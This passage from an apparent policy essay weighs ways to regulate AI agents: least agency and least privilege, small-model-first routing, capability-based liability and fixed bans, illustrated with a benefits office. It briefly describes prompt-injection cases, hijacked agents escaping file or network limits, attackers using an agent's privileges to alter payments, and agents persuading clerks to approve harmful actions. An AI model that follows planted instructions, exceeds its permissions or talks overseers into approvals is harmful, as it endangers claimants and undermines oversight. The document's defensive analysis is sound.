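Security specialists have come closest to a duty that an inspector could enforce. In December 2025 OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities, published a list of ten risks for AI agents. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario link the risks to real incidents, such as hidden prompts that made AI assistants leak data and stolen credentials that let agents operate far beyond their intended scope.

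One principle behind the OWASP list is "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as granting agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. Least privilege limits what an agent can access, while least agency also limits how much it decides for itself. For example, two agents could have the same access to case files, but one drafts a reply only when a clerk asks, while the other chooses which letters to answer and when. The principle also requires the office to ask first whether it needs an agent at all.

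Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) assign the work to particular companies in their report on managing the risks of agents, which accompanies the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research priorities. In their version of least privilege, an agent's permissions change as its task changes.

| Party | What Bengio and colleagues ask of it | Example in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Agent developer | Tie permissions to the current task, rule some actions out entirely, and check and rate-limit the use of tools | The agent can open a file only while it is handling that claimant's letter |
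| Deployer | Fit the limits to its own setting, require fresh authorization for anything outside them, and avoid excessive access to the host computer | A clerk has to agree before the agent opens medical evidence |
| Cloud platform | Provide isolated environments with restricted access to files and networks | The agent can't connect to any address the office hasn't listed |

Whoever controls the product has to enforce the isolation, because an office can't turn off a tool if the vendor hasn't provided a way to do it. This makes vendors directly responsible, which privacy law mostly fails to do.

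Isolation has to cover both files and networks. Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic's argument that an attacker who has hijacked an agent can use unrestricted access to one to escape the limits on the other. They report that OpenAI's coding agents have no network access by default and can edit files only in the current workspace.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that least privilege is "not yet an enforceable regulation", although agencies in several countries recommend it. China's industry ministry tells deployers not to let agents use administrator privileges. The Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. Read literally, this advice rules out an agent that reads claimants' medical evidence, however carefully the office restricts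 it.

The same agencies illustrate their concern with a hypothetical case. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's privileges, and then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent appears to have done it all.

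A law would need to define which permissions matter. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* offers a useful measure: the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. For the benefits office's drafting agent, that outcome is a bad draft in a clerk's queue. If the agent also has a payment tool, the outcome is a stopped payment. An inspector could work out either answer from the list of tools and the approval steps, without measuring the model's skill.

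Under this design, the office would give up the payment tool and block access to medical evidence by default, but could keep its frontier model. This wouldn't satisfy people who regard intelligence itself as the hazard. But the law would rest on a better-supported premise, that an agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have. The studies of Android apps also suggest that inspectors would find many unused permissions to remove.

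The approval step is the weak point. A busy clerk won't read every draft carefully, and OWASP's list includes cases where an agent's confident explanation persuaded people to approve something harmful. People in a hurry also tend to grant every permission at once. Bengio and colleagues quote Huawei Cloud's warning to deployers "not to grant permissions with a single click to save time".

A legislator can partly answer this by relying less on approvals. Removing the payment tool works even if clerks are tired. Amazon's cloud division recommends designing agents so that their autonomy falls automatically when the system detects a security problem, a safeguard that also doesn't depend on a clerk's attention. Safe defaults would also help the village council, which probably employs nobody who could configure an agent. The vendor would do that work once for all its customers.

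### Smaller model first

An organization can set its own default without waiting for a law. Its system sends each request to a smaller model first and records a reason whenever it escalates to a larger one.

Ecolab's *Engagement Kit for Frugal Artificial Intelligence Within Your Organisation* (2025) gives organizations 15 good practices to adapt for their AI charters and names who is responsible for each. A project's steering committee, for example, should set a performance level that matches the need "without exceeding it" and favor the models that use the fewest resources. Ecolab's reason is that general-purpose models are often "overpowered" for a specific task.

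Limiting performance to what the task needs goes further than capability minimization usually does. The limit makes sense if extra performance uses more electricity, but rejecting a better model that uses no more would achieve nothing.

In the benefits office, the log would record a reason for each of the 20,000 letters that the small model passes on, such as low confidence, a mention of eviction or a clerk's request. Once a month, a clerk would check 50 escalated letters and 50 that were not escalated. If the small model had chosen the right queue for nearly all the escalated letters, the office is escalating too often. It is not escalating often enough if the other 50 include a letter from somebody about to lose their home that the small model filed as a change of address.

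At a minute per letter, this check costs $600 a year, more than half of the $1,140 that routing saves on the price of the AI. The routed arrangement also makes more errors than the frontier system. The office would need a reason besides money to adopt the policy, such as using less electricity or sending fewer letters outside its own server.

This design needs neither outside inspection nor fines, but it lasts only as long as managers support it. In a busy month, somebody will probably switch the default to the larger model, and nobody outside will notice. Ecolab recommends appointing a person to coordinate the commitments. That person would resemble a data protection officer but would lack the legal protection from instructions that makes such an officer hard to overrule.

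An office policy is easy to drop, which is also an advantage. If the small model mishandles eviction letters, the office can change the policy the same afternoon without asking a legislature or regulator. For judgments about skill, which nobody can yet measure well, this flexibility may matter more than a penalty.

### Liability that rises with capability

Another approach changes who pays for harm instead of restricting the choice of system. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes strict liability for AI systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its system causes even if the company took reasonable care. The liability would also be joint and several, so an injured person could claim the full amount from any of the companies responsible, and the companies would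 then divide the cost among themselves.

The rule targets companies that create and host such systems. A company could return to ordinary liability, which usually depends on fault, by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or safe, or that it uses little computation. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay, gives examples of the least worrying systems. An auction-bidding bot is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. A small language model is general but neither autonomous nor very capable, and AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, is very capable but narrow.

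Under liability, a court looks at the harm and the kind of system that caused it. Nobody has to define the office's task, judge what the task needed or set a standard of adequacy, which are the steps a deployer can most easily manipulate.

The rule would affect the benefits office mainly through its bills. In the earlier example, hidden instructions caused an expected loss of $4,000 a year if a frontier model could change payments, and $20 if it could only draft. A vendor that had to cover such losses would want to charge for them, and the office could avoid most of the surcharge by giving up the payment tool. The price would then include some of the harm to outsiders that it now leaves out.

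But that choice might not qualify for an exemption under Aguirre's definitions. A system counts as passive only if it would have very little ability to act even after modest modification. Connecting a payment tool to a frontier model is a modest modification, so disconnecting it wouldn't make the system exempt. This rule is reasonable for developers, who can't control what their customers connect. But the office would gain from the safer arrangement only if vendors or insurers chose to charge less for it.

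Britain's Automated Vehicles Act shifts liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle is autonomous enough, and the think tank interface argues for a similar shift with AI agents. Under such a rule, a deployer could reduce its own liability by choosing a more autonomous agent. To prevent this, the law could keep the deployer liable for harm done with any tool that the deployer itself had switched on.

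American courts might resist strict liability for a system's design. According to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work*, influential guidance for judges replaced it in 1998 with a test closer to negligence, which weighs a design's risks against its usefulness. A court applying that test to an AI system would probably ask whether a safer design would have served almost as well, so it would again have to consider necessity and adequacy. Aguirre would avoid this by classifying the most capable systems as abnormally dangerous, a legal category that includes blasting with explosives. That label seems fair for a system that could help someone build a weapon, but a judge may hesitate to apply it to one that drafts letters about housing support.

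Privacy law gives modest support for enforcing the duty through liability. The GDPR gives people a right to compensation, but they have to show that they suffered damage, and an unnecessary question on a form seldom causes damage that a court can measure. If an AI agent wrongly stops a payment, the damage is much easier to prove. Liability therefore suits harms from an agent's actions better than it suits excess capability that nobody has yet misused.

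Liability can't cover large disasters, because no company could pay for them afterward. Aguirre accepts that liability isn't the right way to prevent large-scale risks and would add licensing and hard limits on computation. Small vendors might also be unable to buy insurance, which would leave the market to the largest companies. The exemptions for weak, narrow and passive systems would protect many small vendors, but not those that build on another company's frontier model.

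### Fixed prohibitions

A legislature can also decide the question once, by banning a particular system for a particular use. For example, the Omnibus amended the AI Act to ban, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

Cooley explains that the ban works differently for providers and deployers. A provider may not sell a system made to produce such images, or one without reasonable safeguards whose capabilities make them a foreseeable and reproducible result. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system to make such images, so a newspaper doesn't break it by keeping a general image generator that somebody could misuse. EU law therefore judges providers partly by what their systems can do, and deployers by how they use them.

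A ban for benefits offices might read, "No AI system that reads letters from the public may change a payment without a separate decision by an official." This would allow the keyword classifier and a frontier agent that only drafts. It would forbid a small model with a payment tool, even though that model would rank below the frontier agent in skill. The ban would also have to cover groups of agents that can influence one another, so that an office couldn't evade it by splitting the work between two agents.

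This design would be the cheapest for small organizations to follow because they would only have to read a short list, not run tests. An inspector can check the tools and the approval step without anyone having to argue about necessity. The privacy record is also encouraging because judges find it easier, as in the Schrems case, to forbid an extreme practice than to decide how much of a moderate one is acceptable.

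A fixed ban will also block some useful actions. If an agent discovered an underpayment that it could have corrected overnight, the claimant would still have to wait for an official. Allowing agents to increase payments would remove that delay, but it would also give fraudsters a strong reason to hide instructions for the agent in their letters. The legislature could allow small increases up to a monthly limit, but this would make the rule longer and more complicated.

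Bans also cover only the dangers that legislators have thought of, whereas limits on access can protect people from unforeseen ones too.

### The premises each design needs

| Design | Ranking | Fixed task | Necessity | Adequacy | Less capability, less risk | Outside check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General duty, for safety | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Written necessity case | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the aim is safety | Yes | Partly |
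| Limits on autonomy and access | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Smaller model first | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
| Liability that rises with capability | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | After harm | Yes |
| Fixed prohibitions | No | No | No | No | For the named pair | Yes | Yes |

Limits on access are easier to satisfy than they look, because they require only comparing an agent with the same agent minus one tool and deciding whether the task needs that tool. Liability requires a court to decide whether a system is highly autonomous, general and intelligent, and the answer will change as ordinary models improve. Aguirre defines a system as weak if it performs below human experts at its intended tasks, so a small model that counts as weak today may not in two years.

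These designs can also be combined. An office could have a legal duty to remove unused tools, follow its own policy of trying the small model first, and pay damages if its agent mistakenly stopped somebody's rent money. But an office that follows an official checklist may argue in court that it did everything the law required. A legislature that wants both a checklist and liability for damages should state whether following the checklist is a defense.
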